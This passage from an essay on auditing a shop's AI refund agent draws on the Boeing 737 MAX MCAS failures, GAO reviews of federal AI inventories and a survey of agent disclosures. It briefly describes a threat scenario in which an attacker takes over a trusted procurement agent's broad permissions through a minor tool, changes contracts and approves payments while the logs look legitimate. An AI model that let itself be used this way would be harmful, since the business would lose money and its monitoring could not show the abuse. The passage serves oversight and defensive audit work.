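An alert needs to reopen only the rows that the change affects. Giving the payment key wider permissions affects only the refund row, while a new model affects all six. Until someone has reassessed the affected rows, the refund tool can send requests to staff, as it does when an acceptance expires. New reliance on the agent is the hardest change to detect, since an employee can copy the agent's output into a spreadsheet that no log covers. The shop would have to ask its teams about this from time to time.

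### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners don't normally meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

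The project's chief engineer told the committee's staff that Boeing would have to update the certification plans after such a change. But an international review cited by the committee found that neither the certification plans nor the preliminary safety assessment described the extension to low speeds. Under the new limit, the stabiliser could move much further than the original safety assessment specified, according to Indonesia's accident report, quoted by the Anchorage Daily News (2019). According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing did not rerun its safety assessments on the updated software.

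The original assessment rated an unintended MCAS movement as "major", a less severe category than "catastrophic", partly because Boeing expected pilots to react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and found the result catastrophic. According to the Indonesian conclusions reproduced by AirInsight, the "major" rating meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously.

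Boeing's managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot asked an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed, believing MCAS was "still as originally designed", according to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general quoted in The Columbian. The House committee could not determine whether the pilot knew of the redesign when he asked.

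Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the expanded MCAS in test flights. The inspector general partly confirms this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training did not. Boeing had also submitted no certification documents detailing it.

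In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. Another 157 died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March. FAA engineers first examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing's defence shows why telling somebody about a change isn't enough. A developer who mentions a higher refund limit to the payments team has informed the shop, but Adler's acceptance still covers only the old limit. The shop could prevent this by having the refund tool read its limit from the signed acceptance record, so that nobody could raise the limit without a new signature.

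The reassessment also has to cover more than the part that changed. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) points out that certification of a modified aircraft focuses on the change and the areas it affects. The sensor was neither new nor affected by MCAS, so it fell outside that focus. The review team, which included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change".

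If the shop raised its refund limit to 1,000 dollars, for example, it would need to reassess the risk of accepting customers' photos as proof of damage. The agent would check the photos the same way as before, but a customer could now get ten times as much money with a forged one.

### The procurement agent

An agent can also become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose owners check its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions. An attacker then gains its permissions through a minor tool and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

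Boeing expanded MCAS's authority without updating the assessment to match. A daily comparison of permissions would have caught a change like that, but it would find nothing in the procurement scenario if the agent's permissions were the same on the day of the attack as at deployment, as they may be. Those permissions were too broad from the start, and the damage their misuse could do grew over time. The owners could have noticed this only by tracking which other agents had begun to use the agent's output, or by repeating the original assessment on a fixed date even though nothing seemed to have changed.

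### Testing from the register and from the logs

An audit checks whether the records still match the running system. Warehouse auditors pick items from the stock list and look for them on the shelves, then pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list. The shop's auditor can check the agent against its records in both directions too.

The auditor starts from the register, picks an entry and tests its claims on the live system. For refunds, the auditor would repeat the 101-dollar test and ask for evidence that the clerk checked the total every working day and that Brandt moved the daily cap to the provider by 30 April, as he had promised. These tests can show that a recorded limit isn't enforced, even if no customer has ever reached it, but they can't reveal an action that nobody listed.

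To find unlisted actions, the auditor starts from the logs. The auditor takes refunds from the provider's records, which the agent can't alter, and traces each one back to the register. The auditor then checks whether the action was on the list and whether the acceptance in force that day covered the model, tool and amount. In the procurement scenario, a fraudulent payment would pass both checks because approving payments was on the list, so the auditor would also have to check whether anyone had ordered the goods.

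Three further checks concern the people involved:

- **Authority.** Did the signatory hold the post on the day of signing, and did the post allow a loss of that size? Adler may accept up to 25,000 dollars, but three separate entries of 12,000 dollars could exceed that if one attack could trigger them all.
- **Expiry.** Did the agent take any action after its acceptance had run out?
- **Quality of approvals.** How long did reviewers take, and how many planted bad requests did they refuse? An employee who approved 40 refunds in two minutes spent three seconds on each.

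The auditor also has to decide how many logged actions to trace. Count an action as a deviation if it was unlisted, over a limit or without a valid acceptance. If 5% of all actions were deviations, the chance of finding none among 59 random ones would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If 5% of actions were deviations, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 59 would be just under 5%, so a clean sample of 59 supports a deviation rate below 5% at 95% confidence. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance would be 5.1%. If the auditor finds one deviation among the 59, the true rate could be as high as 7.8% at the same confidence level. To allow for one deviation and still support the 5% limit, the auditor needs to sample 93 actions and choose that number in advance. Drawing more actions after a bad result until the total looks acceptable would invalidate the confidence level.

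A rate below 5% is also limited reassurance, because 5% of the roughly 36,400 refunds the agent issues each year is 1,820. The sample would probably miss an attack too. A 12,000-dollar attack takes 120 refunds, and a sample of 59 refunds from the whole year has only about an 18% chance of including any of them.

The auditor should draw the sample from refunds alone. If the agent reads ten orders for every refund it issues, a sample of 59 from both kinds of action would contain only about five refunds. The auditor doesn't need to sample where software can compare every refund with its limit and expiry date. Sampling is for questions that need a person's judgment, such as whether the customer's photo showed a broken lamp.

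### What auditors found in federal AI inventories

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 20 agencies for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies had given comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as a missing life cycle stage, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its next inventory as a correction, but GAO found that gaps remained.

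The lists also have to keep up with rapid growth in AI use. Reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks more closely at one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Of the 126 active uses in the IRS's June 2025 inventory, 62 had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter did not state the expected benefit. In November 2022, the IRS began developing a tool to spot possible insider threats, but it did not list the tool in the inventory until June 2025.

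GAO also read documents and interviewed officials to look for AI uses missing from the inventory. It found several tools that help build criminal cases, and AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. The IRS officials responsible for the ID.me contract had not known that the company was using AI.

GAO found something similar to the MCAS problem in the inventory entry for an IRS model. The IRS had built the model to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other units later began using it to choose whom to audit for suspected noncompliance, but the inventory still had only one entry. IRS officials saw no need for more because all three uses had a similar goal. GAO replied that a new context can bring new risks. This seems right, because a model that picks useful returns for research may be bad at identifying who has broken the rules.

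The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. Its officials said they would rather receive a partial entry than none. That is reasonable, because a demanding form discourages people from registering a system at all. GAO suggested making key fields compulsory from the start, which would help only if there were few of them. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

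GAO found that the Small Business Administration had published no AI inventory before March 2026. Officials said they couldn't determine why because of missing documentation and staff turnover.

These inventories list uses of AI, which is easier than listing the actions a system can take. Many of the faults are also minor, such as a missing statement of benefits, which endangers nobody. The unlisted systems are more worrying because an agency can't apply its safeguards to a system it doesn't know it has.

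### What developers disclose about their agents

If the shop bought its agent instead of building it, its auditor would depend heavily on what the developer discloses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It includes eight kinds of safety information for each agent, such as test results and known incidents. Of these 240 fields, 135 had no public information.

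| Topic | Finding among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | 20 document a way to pause or stop it; 4 that run autonomously document none |
| Monitoring | 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit |
| Internal safety results | 25 disclose none |
| Testing by third parties | 23 have no information; 3 document it |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 have one |

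Staufer and colleagues also rated autonomy on a scale from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants usually fall between 1 and 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. Agents that businesses build on a vendor's platform often change level. For example, a person configures a HubSpot Breeze agent at levels 1 to 3, and it can then run at level 5 whenever a record changes. HubSpot requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can act without it. An auditor who checked only the default setting would get the reviewer field wrong.

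The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so an empty field may mean that a developer has a safeguard but hasn't described it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. Developers may also have published more since the end of 2025. A buyer can ask for the missing information before signing a contract, when the developer has the most reason to provide it.

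### Who audits, and what a certificate leaves open

An internal auditor knows the company's systems and can test them at any time, but works for the company that wants the release to go ahead. Boeing had a version of this arrangement, in which the FAA authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In December 2015, one of these employees asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. MCAS did have this vulnerability, and the aircraft still entered service with that design. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General later concluded that the arrangement did not ensure these employees were adequately independent.

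The employee had the expertise to ask the right question. An internal auditor also needs the power to keep a question open until somebody answers it with evidence. In the shop, the auditor should report to the owners or the board, not to Noor or the product manager.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier also comes from outside, but checks how the organisation manages AI in general. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. In that time, the shop could replace its model several times and add a dozen tools without losing the certificate.

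Many vendors also offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls in areas such as data security. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms tend to define safety through this kind of compliance instead of tests of their agents. HubSpot, for instance, has several compliance certifications and says that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. A SOC 2 report can be good evidence that a vendor protects stored customer data, but it doesn't show how often the vendor's agent refunds the wrong order. A buyer should ask which systems the certificate or report covers, when the auditors did their work, and whether anybody tested the agent itself.

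Independent assessors can supply such a test. They may try attacks that the shop's staff wouldn't think of, and they have no stake in the release date. But they see only what the client shows them, and their results describe only the version they tested. For a small shop, the best time to hire one is probably just before Adler decides whether to renew the acceptance in June, when new evidence can still change the decision.

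Critics say that audits mostly check paperwork. The 737 MAX strongly supports this criticism, because an auditor who confirmed only that every required document existed would have passed the aircraft. The inspector general's office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them.

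Testing the live system answers part of this criticism, because it shows whether a 101-dollar refund actually fails, whatever the documents say. Checking paperwork also helps. GAO found the reused tax model by comparing an entry with what officials told it. But both checks measure whether the system matches its register, and an accurate register can still contain a bad decision. The auditor can at least check whether the reasons in the entry still hold, such as the reason for keeping the daily cap in the refund tool.
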